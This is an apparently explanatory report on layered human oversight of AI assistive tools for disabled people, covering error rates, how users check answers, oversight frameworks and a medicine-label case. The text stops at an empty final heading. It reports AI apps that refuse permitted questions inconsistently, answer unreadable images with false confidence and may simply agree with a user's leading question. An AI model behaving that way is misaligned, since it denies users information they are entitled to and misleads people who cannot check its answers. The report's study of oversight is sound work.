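# Layered human oversight of AI assistive technologies

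## What are AI assistive technologies, and what is cascading oversight?

AI assistive technologies are products and services that use artificial intelligence to maintain or improve what a disabled person can do. Some describe a room to a blind person or turn speech into captions for a deaf person. Others suggest words to people who cannot speak, help steer a wheelchair, or raise the alarm after a fall. All of them make mistakes, which the user (the disabled person who relies on the device) often cannot easily notice. Cascading oversight is one way to deal with this problem. Several people or organisations check the device, each with a defined task and a defined power to act, and rules set out when a case passes from one to the next. For example, a case might pass from the user to a remote helper, then to a pharmacist or a carer, and then to the maker and the regulator. It is not yet known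 whether the extra checking makes the devices more reliable, or how much time, privacy and control the user loses as a result.

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Assistive technology*, defines an assistive product as any external product whose main purpose is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence. Examples include spectacles, wheelchairs and phone apps. Assistive technology is a broader term that also covers the related services and know-how. WHO's *Improving access to Assistive Technology* estimates that 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product today and that more than 3.5 billion will by 2050, though in some places access is as low as 3%.

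*From Technical Performance to Assistive Validity* (Giraldo and Sacchi, 2026) uses the label "AI-enabled" for devices that depend at least partly on software that classifies information, recognises patterns, makes predictions, generates content or adapts to the person. For the user, the difference is how much of the activity the device takes on. Spectacles sharpen the page, but the wearer still does the reading. A label-reading app reads the text for the user and may also answer a question about how many tablets to take. Giraldo and Sacchi stress that such answers are probabilistic and can seem plausible when they are wrong. This makes a wrong dose harder for the user to notice than a scratched lens.

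### Four kinds of device

The most familiar AI assistive technologies give their users information. A blind person can photograph a tin, a letter or a street corner, and an app such as Seeing AI or Be My AI describes the picture and answers follow-up questions. Captioning turns sound into text. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a study for the American Foundation for the Blind, notes that software is increasingly replacing the people who used to type captions.

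Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) tools add to or replace a person's speech. They range from picture boards to tablets with a synthetic voice. AI now generates some of those voices and predicts what the user is typing. Accepting a whole suggested sentence saves a lot of effort for someone who selects letters one at a time with an eye tracker. The listener then takes the sentence as the user's own, regardless of who or what composed it.

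A third group of technologies moves the user or objects. A powered wheelchair with obstacle sensors can slow down or correct its course in a doorway. The user of a robot arm pushes a joystick roughly towards a cup, and the software works out the rest of the reach and the grip. Engineers call this shared control, meaning that the user's and the machine's commands jointly determine the movement.

Monitoring devices work without a command from the user. A fall detector on the wrist or ceiling classifies movements as falls or non-falls, and alerts a relative or a call centre when it registers a fall. The alert goes to someone other than the user, who may be lying on the floor, or may only have sat down heavily in an armchair and not want anyone to come.

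The time between an output and its consequences differs greatly across these devices. Someone using a device to read a medicine bottle can ask another person before taking the medicine, but when a wheelchair misjudges a kerb, the user has no time to call anyone.

### Slow influence and single decisions

Over months, an assistive device changes what its user can choose or do. Someone who can read her own post with a device no longer has to wait for a neighbour to come round. A device can also restrict its user. A wheelchair that stops at every tight gap keeps its rider out of a small café, and word suggestions that favour stock phrases may gradually make a sharp-tongued person sound bland.

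An output can also shape one immediate, consequential decision, such as whether to swallow a tablet or step off the kerb. Hanuschock and Silverman urge the most caution here, asking developers to give users realistic expectations so that nobody relies too heavily on AI for transport safety or for reading medical information.

The distinction matters because a check that suits one kind of influence may do nothing for the other. A second person can confirm a dose, but checking that a user's vocabulary is not shrinking takes records over time and the user's own view of them, not just a look at one sentence. Such records are scarce. Giraldo and Sacchi compared 16 methods for evaluating AI assistive technology and found only two that explicitly assessed everyday outcomes over time.

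Cascading oversight mostly checks individual decisions, but it also affects the user gradually. Requiring a stranger to check every medicine label may prevent a wrong dose and still leave the user less free to manage her medicines in private.

### The terms of oversight

*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. A human in the loop must review or approve an individual output before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system's behaviour and can step in, but does not approve each output.

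Different disciplines use "in the loop" and "on the loop" inconsistently, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test to distinguish them. A person is in the loop if no output can take effect without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces outputs by default but the person can stop or change them. In the paper's example, a self-driving car waits for the driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or stop it, so the driver can at most adjust its settings beforehand.

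The test is easy to apply to assistive devices. If an AAC tablet speaks a suggested sentence only after the user selects it, the user is in the loop. If a fall detector calls for help unless the wearer cancels within half a minute, the wearer is on the loop.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, sort the same terms by risk, with humans in the loop for medium and high risks and on the loop for low ones. This is sensible advice about where to put people, but a poor way to define the terms. Steering a wheelchair is risky, but the rider can only be on the loop for each small correction because nobody could approve them all in time.

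A layer is a person, team or body with both a defined task of checking the device and a defined power to act. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that the literature tends to invoke human oversight without saying which human reviews, on what evidence, or with what authority to overrule. A son who glances at his mother's fall-detector app now and then is not a layer, but he becomes one if he has agreed to answer every alert and has the authority to send an ambulance.

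Escalation means passing a case to another layer because a rule, a risk signal or a person calls for it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe an operator who detects a risk that she cannot deal with herself and flags it to a developer who can. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles, so one person may fill both. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats this overlap as the normal case, in which the human in the loop is a user who must also prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions. This is awkward for assistive technology, because a blind person who uses an app to read a label cannot see the label to check the app's reading.

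A reviewer's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs they let through, and their false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs they stop or question. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to detect errors, from response bias, the readiness to report an error on given evidence. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms, without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

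How suspicious a reviewer ought to be depends on what each mistake costs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) works this out for AI systems that review the output of other AI systems, with an expected cost of

$$C_{\text{miss}} \times (\text{miss rate}) + C_{\text{FA}} \times (\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where the two *C*s are the cost of one miss and of one false alarm, and the batch contains equal numbers of correct and flawed items. Reviewers that received only the finished work missed 1.4% of the flawed items and rejected 39% of the correct ones. When they also received a detailed record of how the other system had reached its answer, misses fell to zero and false alarms rose to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, that is 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the extra suspicion pays only if a miss costs more than about fifteen times as much as a false alarm. For a heart drug it may well. For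 a tin of soup it does not. Human reviewers will have different rates, but they face the same trade.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy dropped significantly, even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS concludes that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

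### A medicine label, step by step

Suppose Ana, who is blind, photographs the label on a new bottle of tablets. Her app tells her that each tablet contains 200 mg and that she should take one in the evening, but she remembers her doctor mentioning 100 mg. Under the app's instructions, users who doubt anything about a medicine should not take it and should call a sighted assistant.

Ana calls a remote assistant, who looks at the bottle through her phone's camera. He reads the label aloud before she tells him what the app said, which reduces the risk of automation bias. He reads 100 mg. He also notices that a pharmacy sticker covers part of the directions, and Ana now wonders whether one tablet is the right amount. The assistant's job is to read the label, and he has no authority to advise on doses, so under a second rule the case goes to the pharmacist.

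The pharmacist opens the prescription record and confirms that the dose is one 100 mg tablet each evening. With Ana's permission, the assistant sends the photograph and the correct reading to the app's maker. An engineer there finds that the software often misreads digits on curved bottles and changes the app to request a second photograph from another angle.

Each layer in this story has something the previous one lacked. Ana knows what her doctor told her, the assistant can see, the pharmacist has the record and the professional authority, and the engineer can compare many failures and change the software. Ana is in the loop throughout, since nothing happens until she swallows a tablet. The engineer's correction protects only doses after that evening's, a form of on-the-loop control that Baum and Laux call asynchronous. The cascade also required Ana to have two conversations and give up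 some privacy, since a stranger now knows what she takes.

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app for two weeks, sometimes to identify medicines and confirm doses. The app ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, and its errors included confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. One respondent in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) grew suspicious because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Say It My Way*, studied 11 blind users of Be My AI, whose reflections suggested a need for ways to verify its answers when the stakes are high. Users can check an answer with a second app, which spares them a call to a stranger, but both apps can make the same mistake if they work from the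 same blurred photograph.

The weak point of Ana's cascade is that it starts only if she doubts the answer. Some errors are obvious. A blind person told Hanuschock and Silverman about an app that read the directions on a tube of ointment as "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." But a doubled strength sounds ordinary, and if Ana's doctor had never mentioned a number, she would have had no reason to call anyone. The error would have done no harm that evening, since one tablet was the right amount, but she could miss a misread number of tablets in the same way. The maker could remove the dependence on doubt by sending every medicine label to a human. A reviewer would then see the silent errors, but every correctly read label would count as a false alarm, and Ana would have to make a call for each new bottle.

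"Cascading oversight" describes arrangements of this kind. It is not a recognised standard, so no official text fixes how many layers a cascade must have, who staffs them or what triggers a handover. Similar designs exist under other names. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), for example, proposes a system for healthcare in which AI agents in ascending tiers check one another's reasoning. A case moves up according to its assessed risk, the agents' confidence, their level of agreement or an explicit flag, and human clinicians are brought in only when preset conditions are met. Most of the layers are software, so the paper offers more guidance on escalation rules than on how people behave as reviewers. However, one of its findings bears directly on Ana's problem. Requests for human review often came when the agents were more confident, so a rule that called in a person only when the agents were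 unsure would have missed many of those cases.

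## What errors do these technologies make, and can their users detect them?

Ana caught her misread label because she happened to remember a number. Nobody knows how often users miss such errors, since people cannot report mistakes they didn't notice. Much of the evidence on the errors they did notice comes from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), which surveyed 1,735 US adults between July and October 2025. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results in March, and Hanuschock and Silverman reported the results on AI as assistive technology in August.

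### Who reports harm

All the participants used AI at least occasionally, and 1,070 had a disability or health condition while 665 did not. AFB developed the questions with more than 15 disability organisations and let people answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. One question asked whether a tool had ever made a mistake that hurt the user or made their life harder.

Among people who used AI to describe pictures or read text aloud, 21% of blind and low-vision users (61 of 290) reported a harmful mistake, compared with 9% of sighted disabled users and 9% of nondisabled users. For captions, 24% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users (13 of 54) reported one, compared with 4% of nondisabled users. Hanuschock and Silverman report 15% for hearing users with other disabilities, but their count of 57 out of 473 is 12%.

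One explanation they offer is that the disability that makes the tool useful can also leave the user unable to check it. Captions raise the same problem as labels, because a hearing person can compare a caption with the voice, while a deaf person may have only the caption.

The description figures fit this explanation well, since sighted disabled people can check a picture as easily as nondisabled people and reported harm at the same rate. The caption figures fit it less well, because disabled users who could hear still reported harm about three times as often as nondisabled users. Some of these disabled users may find speech hard to process, but the published figures do not separate them from the rest.

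Frequency of use probably matters too. Of the blind and low-vision users, 51% used descriptions every day, compared with 9% of sighted users. People who ask more questions have more chances to be harmed, even if they check the answers equally well. Blind users may also rely on the apps for more serious material, such as medical and financial documents. The survey cannot separate these causes, so the 21% does not measure how risky any single answer is.

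The sample also has limits. About 79% of participants were white and 72% had a university degree. Only 54 were deaf or hard-of-hearing caption users, so with sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. The people least able to check for errors are also the most likely to have missed them, which would make the figures for blind and deaf users too low.

The accuracy ratings hint that blind users miss errors. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call descriptions "mostly accurate" (59% against 52%), but less likely to say this of captions (50% against 59%). Silverman and colleagues infer that disabled people are better at detecting errors in captions than in descriptions. This is plausible, but 473 of the 527 disabled caption users could hear, so the comparison is largely between blind people who cannot see the picture and hearing people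 who can listen to the speech.

### What goes wrong

Some of the mistakes were serious. One participant used AI to help with tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, the software that reads a computer's text aloud. The AI's information would have caused serious filing mistakes if the participant had not checked it with a human. Captions showed another person the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony, and falsely attributed a racial slur to someone's coworker. One participant found captions "horrible" at transcribing the speech of some AAC devices, a problem for deaf people talking to AAC users.

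In both the tax case and the case of the app's instruction to chew an ointment, the user found the mistake in time. Stories like these over-represent errors that someone caught. Researchers get closer to a true error rate by checking the answers themselves, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did for the 551 diary entries in their study. The app's opening descriptions, which its instructions limited to one sentence, contained no errors in 91.8% of entries. Errors were much more common in answers to follow-up questions. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, 22.2% received a partly or wholly wrong answer. The figure was 34.6% for questions about text, the most common kind. Many of these errors were subtle, such as a wrong address or cooking time. The data date from late 2024, so newer models may well do better.

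The app also declined to answer 10.8% of the questions, often because it classified the content as sensitive. It did so inconsistently, repeatedly refusing one participant's questions about gender or eye colour but giving another a full transcript of a letter about his salary. When text was unreadable, the app still answered and sounded confident. Users therefore could not judge whether a picture was clear by whether the app answered.

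Mistakes can also spoil a whole task when AI gives instructions or acts for the user. *Lost in Instructions* (Reddy, Balasubramanian et al., 2026) found that AI tools often made inadequate product manuals worse for blind users by giving incomplete, incoherent or misleading guidance. In *Are We There Yet?* (Ashok, 2026), eight blind people gave 1,258 commands to an agent that operates desktop software over three weeks. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, succeeded on 52.5% of the commands. Some failures came from poor planning, and in others the agent lost track of the user's constraints. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so that success rate is probably out of date.

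### How blind users check an answer

Many blind users expect AI to make mistakes. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind screen reader users and found that they were habitually sceptical of AI. Many errors are hard to check without sight, and *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) examines how 26 blind people verify what these tools tell them. But sceptical users can still check badly. *I look at it as the king of knowledge* (Adnin and Das, 2024) found that some blind users had mistaken ideas about how generative AI works.

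The University of Maryland study of Be My AI by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues records how participants checked the app's answers in daily life. Its 11 participants tried five tasks in a laboratory and then used the app on their own for ten days while keeping a diary, producing 418 interactions. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026), which covered the study in October, focused on the length of the app's answers. In the typical diary interaction, the user contributed 10 words and the app 160.

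Users can most easily detect an error by comparing the answer with what they already know. A participant who asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad heard "February 2024" and knew it could not be that old. But a few participants accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to verify. Another participant assumed that the app would report only what was on a package.

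Touch works well for finding things, and one participant used her cane to check the app's directions to a door. But people cannot read flat print by touch, and many packages feel alike. *It's trained by non-disabled people* describes an earlier experiment in which blind people used a prototype to recognise common foods such as canned goods and bags of chips. They noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the items had similar shapes and sizes.

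Some users check an answer by repeating the question. One Maryland participant did this for colours, especially blacks, greys and navies, and trusted an answer that stayed the same, but a model can make the same mistake twice. A leading question is an even weaker test. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, the user asked whether the price was actually $69.99. The app corrected itself after challenges like this, but Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues could not tell whether it had analysed the picture again or merely agreed with the user. A new photograph and a neutral question, such as "What is the price?", would give the app no hint of the expected answer.

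Comparing apps is a weaker check than it seems, even with a fresh photograph, because both apps may make the same errors. Suppose two apps each misread one label in ten. Both will be wrong on one label in a hundred if their errors are independent, but on nearly one in ten if they fail on the same labels, and the user may then take their agreement as confirmation. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI use similar models, which makes shared errors more likely.

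Flagging doubtful answers would help users, but most apps give them little information of this kind. Hildebrandt (2026), in *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, reports research showing that AI systems cannot reliably distinguish knowledge from qualified guesswork. A confidence score from such a system could therefore also mislead users. For now, users must check answers themselves. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, found that fabricated and contradictory advice meant blind people had to do more checking when they used AI to solve computer problems.

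Several Maryland participants preferred to ask a sighted person about medicines. A sighted person can settle questions that further prompting cannot. In the diary study, for example, an app reported no visible blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a friend nearby saw some.

### What asking a person costs in privacy

AFB asked users of visual description whether they would rather have an AI tool or a human read sensitive material to them. If the tool neither saved nor shared the images, 60% preferred the AI. If it shared them with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred it. Their choice seems to depend on who gets to see the material. A user who sends a bank statement to a company's model and then asks a stranger to confirm the reading exposes it to both the company and the stranger.

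These were answers to hypothetical questions, and people may choose differently when they have to pay. Still, the answers count against the common assumption, which Hanuschock and Silverman describe, that disabled people will readily give up privacy for access. In the wider sample, 36% of disabled participants put privacy ahead of the efficiency and independence that AI offers, compared with 43% of nondisabled participants.

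Blind users also cannot always control what they reveal. Apps advise them not to photograph personal information, but Stony Brook Medicine's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* (2025) points out that users may capture private objects by accident, and that some of their questions are about personal items. It describes software that hides only high-risk details, such as account numbers, and leaves the rest visible. This could make it safer to show a picture to a human checker, but the checker could not verify a number that the software had hidden.

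### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. It can show how often a model is wrong, but a user who acts on the answers is hurt by the errors she fails to catch. Treating the user as the reviewer, the share of all answers that are wrong and go unnoticed is

$$\text{error rate} \times \text{miss rate}.$$

A more accurate model is not automatically safer. Its remaining errors may be harder to notice, or users may check less because it is usually right, and either would cancel some of the benefit. In an invented example, one app misreads 5% of labels, but so oddly that users catch 90% of the errors. A second app misreads only 2%, but so plausibly that users catch just 10% of the errors. Over 1,000 labels, the first app leaves 5 unnoticed errors and the second leaves 18.

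Test conditions also affect which errors are found. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues observe that existing sets of blind people's visual questions mostly pair one image with one question, whereas their participants' conversations typically ran to three turns. In the diary study, most of the trouble arose in follow-up questions, so a test of opening descriptions alone would have missed it. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which two reading tools recognised every word in material like magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces like pill bottles. Some users never get a usable picture. One Be My AI user tried many angles and distances without getting a clear photograph of a bottle, a problem that cannot show up in a test on clear photographs.

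User ratings are not a reliable way to find errors, because people can be satisfied with an answer they don't know is wrong. Participants in the diary study gave the app an average of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust, despite its wrong answers. Low trust ratings typically came when people discovered an error by acting on the answer straight away or asking a sighted person.

Giraldo and Sacchi found similar gaps in the methods for evaluating AI assistive technology. Of the 16 methods they reviewed, 15 explicitly covered the person and nine the activity, such as reading or moving about. Only three assessed properties specific to AI, and only one assessed participation, meaning involvement in everyday life. None combined full coverage of the person, activity, participation and environment with tests of the AI and monitoring over time. An evaluator could therefore find that a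 label reader is accurate, or that people like it, without learning whether its users now manage their medicines with less help.

The review proposes "assistive validity" as a broader standard, which would link technical performance to the user's control over the device and to outcomes that matter to them. This is a sensible target, but nobody has tested it as a measure, and buyers cannot yet use it to compare two apps.

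### The harm of withholding the tools

Many people who know about these errors still find the tools worth using. In the AFB survey, 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI descriptions. Of all description users, 65% rated them mostly or extremely accurate and only 1% rated them not at all accurate. These ratings cannot account for silent errors, and a survey of AI users leaves out people who never started using AI. Daily use by half of the blind and low-vision users is stronger evidence that the tools are useful, because people seldom keep using a tool that does nothing for them.

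The diary study gives some idea of what they would lose. A Paralympic athlete used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. Another participant used it to find things he had packed for a house move. Without the app, the two participants might have had to interrupt what they were doing or find someone to ask.

Refusing to answer can therefore also do harm, particularly when the information is private. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that developers' safety decisions can create artificial barriers to information that blind people might struggle to get privately any other way. Hanuschock and Silverman ask developers not to censor descriptions or captions without the user's consent. If a developer stopped its tool from reading medicine labels, this would prevent some wrong doses, but users would still need to identify their bottles, so some would ask a neighbour and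 others would guess.

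## Who can oversee such a device, and what can each of them do?

Users miss some errors however carefully they check, so layered oversight involves other people too. Each of them helps only if they can notice a problem and act on it in time.

Gaube and colleagues offer a detailed scheme for working out who should do what. It grew out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in fields such as computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. The scheme's premise is that someone has to assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them time to do it. Hospitals have managers for this, but in a private home the job often falls to whoever is there.

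### The task and three kinds of oversight

The scheme separates the task from its oversight. The task layer contains the job, the AI system that does or helps with it, any people who use the system, and the rules and routines they work under. In Ana's case, the job is to find out the dose, the app is the AI system, Ana is its user, and the main rule is to call a sighted assistant if in doubt.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people try to stop or correct single outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, they look for patterns across many outputs and can retrain or redesign the AI system or change how it is used. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual obligations.

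These categories are broad, so one can include several steps of a cascade. Ana, the sighted assistant and the pharmacist all work in real time, and the engineer who changes the app works at the systemic level. Nobody in Ana's story does compliance work, but a regulator would if it ordered the maker to fix the app.

Overseers at every layer follow the same loop. They monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, and then intervene or deliberately leave things alone. Escalation counts as an intervention. Because an intervention changes the task, they then go back to monitoring. The pace varies widely. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist completes the loop for each brain scan, while senior clinicians and safety staff review patterns of errors every week or month.

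### What an overseer needs

According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can monitor a device only if they receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and there must be an intervention that would work in the circumstances.

Oversight fails if any one of the five preconditions is missing, so small weaknesses add up. If an overseer met each precondition in 90% of the cases in which they had met the earlier ones, they would meet all five in only 59% of cases (0.9⁵). Improving one precondition also achieves little while another is missing. For example, a louder alarm does not help a carer who has no authority to switch the device off.

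How hard oversight is depends on its purpose. The minimum is for a person to take over when the system fails. When Ana's app shows a message that a photograph is too blurred to read, she only has to call someone. It is harder to catch a wrong answer from a system that seems to be working. The hardest aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to correct wrong answers and leave right ones unchanged.

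In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that the newer list builds on. An overseer needs a real ability to change the system or its effects (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option", as would a button for reporting mistakes if nobody read the reports.

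For Sterz and colleagues, self-control means that a person can choose an action and carry it through. It is important for assistive devices, although it has no heading of its own among the five preconditions. Severe lack of sleep or a seizure can take it away. Many family carers are short of sleep, and some monitoring devices exist because their users may lose consciousness.

Whether people intend to oversee a device depends partly on what the work is like. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. Grading differs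 greatly from care at home, but a daughter who has to approve every reminder from her father's app may well get frustrated too.

### A worked case: automated insulin delivery

Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to hiring, air traffic control, radiology and automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes. The insulin case is the closest to an assistive device because the user wears the device day and night, runs it at home and is harmed if it goes wrong. It differs in that it provides treatment rather than help with seeing, speaking or moving.

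A sensor on the body measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin, even while the user sleeps. The user still has to enter the carbohydrates for meals and start the dose. By Baum and Laux's test, the user is on the loop for background insulin and in the loop for meals. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, with seizures or loss of consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

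The user is the main real-time overseer, sometimes with a parent, another carer or a school nurse. If an alarm warns of low glucose at night, the user looks at the reading, the trend arrow and the amount of insulin still active in the body, and considers whether they feel shaky or sweaty. They judge whether the reading is plausible, since lying on the sensor can produce a false low. They can then accept what the system is doing, override it, change the glucose target for a while, check with a finger prick or switch the automation off. They can do any of these immediately, without asking anyone.

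Systemic oversight is much slower. Clinicians normally review the data every quarter and adjust the settings, though a safety incident can prompt an earlier review. Engineers and data scientists at the manufacturer look for faults across many users and send out software updates. If a wrong setting gives someone too much insulin after dinner, they may have to manage the problem themselves for up to 90 evenings, until the next routine review. The clinician may then struggle to find the cause, because the logs can omit exercise, illness and anything the device failed to upload.

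The published appendix gives this case no compliance layer. Regulators do have a role, since the appendix names US and European authorities and describes the use of these devices as heavily regulated. Gaube and colleagues let each team decide what to cover and deliberately kept the resulting differences. But the appendix does not say who outside the clinic and the company could force a change. Their radiology case suggests that regulators and compliance officers could, since there they examine audits and reports of harm and can order retraining, restrict a system's use or withdraw its approval. However, a person using a device at home does not have the in-house compliance officers that a hospital can employ.

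A completed template does not show that the oversight works. Automated insulin delivery has had encouraging medical results. A 2026 review, *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, cites a large registry study of patients aged 2 to 20 in which these systems significantly reduced the risk of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis. That result covers the device and its overseers together, so it does not show how much the overseers contributed. According to the review, a failed pump, blocked tube or faulty sensor can still interrupt the insulin, and guidelines therefore recommend that users carry backup injections. Without a backup, someone who switched off a faulty pump would still be in danger, because they would stop receiving insulin.

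Research on alarms gives a better idea of what real-time oversight demands. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Of the 515 who used automated insulin delivery, 49% had alarms several times a day and 36% often or always ignored them, compared with 20% of people who had only a glucose monitor. The survey covered one health system, had an 18% response rate, and did not record whether the ignored alarms were correct. Ignoring a false alarm does no harm, but people who ignore alarms out of habit are likely to miss some true ones.

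*Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle* (Altnickel, 2026) describes two weeks of care for one ten-year-old boy. His carers had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights, for one to two hours at a time. Pressure on his sensor produced false low readings, the system cut his insulin in response, and his glucose then rose too far. The carers gave 18 manual corrections. They often watched him for another 90 to 120 minutes in case the correction and the resumed automatic insulin together pushed his glucose too low.

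One selected case cannot show how common such nights are, and the boy's glucose control improved overall. But the case does show that the authority to override a system is not enough. The carers could override it whenever they liked, but their alarms came from the same sensor that had misled the algorithm, so they had to work out each time which alarms were real. Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of research on children and adolescents, identify alarm fatigue as the most common reason for giving up diabetes technology. Too much work for the first overseer can therefore lead to the user losing the device.

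### Checking a text before the user sees it

Insulin users have to step in while the device is running, but someone can check written advice before the patient receives it. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a way to do this for the medication instructions patients receive after a consultation. An AI system adapts the instructions to the patient, for example by using plain language for someone with a cognitive disability or high contrast for someone with low vision.

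A language model writes the text, following templates and rules for the patient's profile. Software then scores how readable the text is, how well it keeps the original meaning and how consistent its facts are. A person must review the text before release if a score misses its threshold, the uncertainty is high or the text contains a safety-critical passage. Typical triggers for review are a missing warning and a dose that contradicts the medication data. Subject experts check that the content is correct and safe, accessibility specialists check that it fits the patient's profile, and end users judge whether it is easy to understand.

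Supervisors watch how often texts go to review and which errors recur, perhaps in instructions for several drugs at once, but they do not read every text. The system's owners can then change the templates, rules or thresholds, and they log each change with the evidence for it. An auditor could use the log to trace a new rule back to the mistakes that prompted it.

This design fixes the weakness in Ana's cascade, which started only because she doubted the answer. The software compares the dose with the medication data, so an error can reach a reviewer even if the patient suspects nothing. The comparison needs reliable data, however, and an app that reads any label on any bottle usually has none. Readability scores cannot replace this data, because a sentence with the wrong dose is as easy to read as one with the right dose.

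The rule about safety-critical passages could also undo one of the main aims of Jerry and colleagues' design, which is to avoid having people review everything. Nearly every medication instruction includes a dose, so if a dose counts as safety-critical, almost every text will go to a reviewer.

Jerry and colleagues have built the system but report no user study, so it is unknown whether their reviewers would catch the errors that matter or whether patients would understand the instructions better. They say they still need to test how well the automatic scores match human judgement.

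### What each overseer sees and can stop

The table below applies these ideas to assistive devices in general. The times are approximate, and a particular service may give someone more or less power.

| Layer | What they see | How fast they can act | What they may stop | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | The output, their own body and surroundings, and what they want to do | Seconds, if the alert reaches them | Their own next step, and usually the device | Errors they cannot perceive, and times when they are asleep or unwell |
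| Remote helper | Whatever the user's camera shows during a call | Seconds to minutes once connected | Nothing directly, but they can advise the user to wait | Anything outside the picture, including the user's history |
| Family or paid carer | Daily routines, plus any readings or alerts the user shares | Minutes if nearby and awake | The device or a setting, if they have access | Alerts they sleep through, and wishes the user has not expressed |
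| Clinician or therapist | Medical records and device data over weeks or months | Days to months | A prescription, a setting or a recommendation to use the device | Events missing from the logs, and what the user can manage at home |
| Maker | Error reports and data from many users | Days to months | A feature or software version, for everyone | Errors that nobody reports, and one person's circumstances |
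| Regulator | Test evidence, audits and reports of serious harm | Weeks to years | The sale or approved use of a product | Late or incomplete reports, and small harms that never reach it |

Overseers lower in the table generally see more cases but act later. The people closest to the user therefore have to limit the harm until someone further away, working from a sufficiently detailed report, can remove its source. Assigning an overseer to every row does not settle who acts first. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility.

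Remote helpers have the least direct power. *Diabetes Care Disparities in Deaf/Hard of Hearing and Blind/Low Vision Populations* (Hughes, Mirus and colleagues, 2024) explains that sighted people on services such as Be My Eyes and Aira describe what the user's camera shows. These helpers can influence events only through what they tell the user.

Carers may have almost no power over a device or nearly all of it. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people with cognitive impairment, and 14 relatives and doctors who described how others with cognitive impairment used AI systems. One man tried to change the time of a reminder, but the system required face recognition from a second person. At the other extreme, one interviewee said of a man who could not manage the steps himself, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." In Gaube and colleagues'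 terms, that carer has moved into the task layer. If the carer chooses wrongly, there may be nobody else at home to notice.

Clinicians have more formal authority but can misjudge a user's abilities. Hughes and colleagues cite the case of a blind or low-vision patient whose healthcare team would not reconnect an insulin pump after surgery because they assumed the patient could not manage diabetes competently.

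### The user as first overseer

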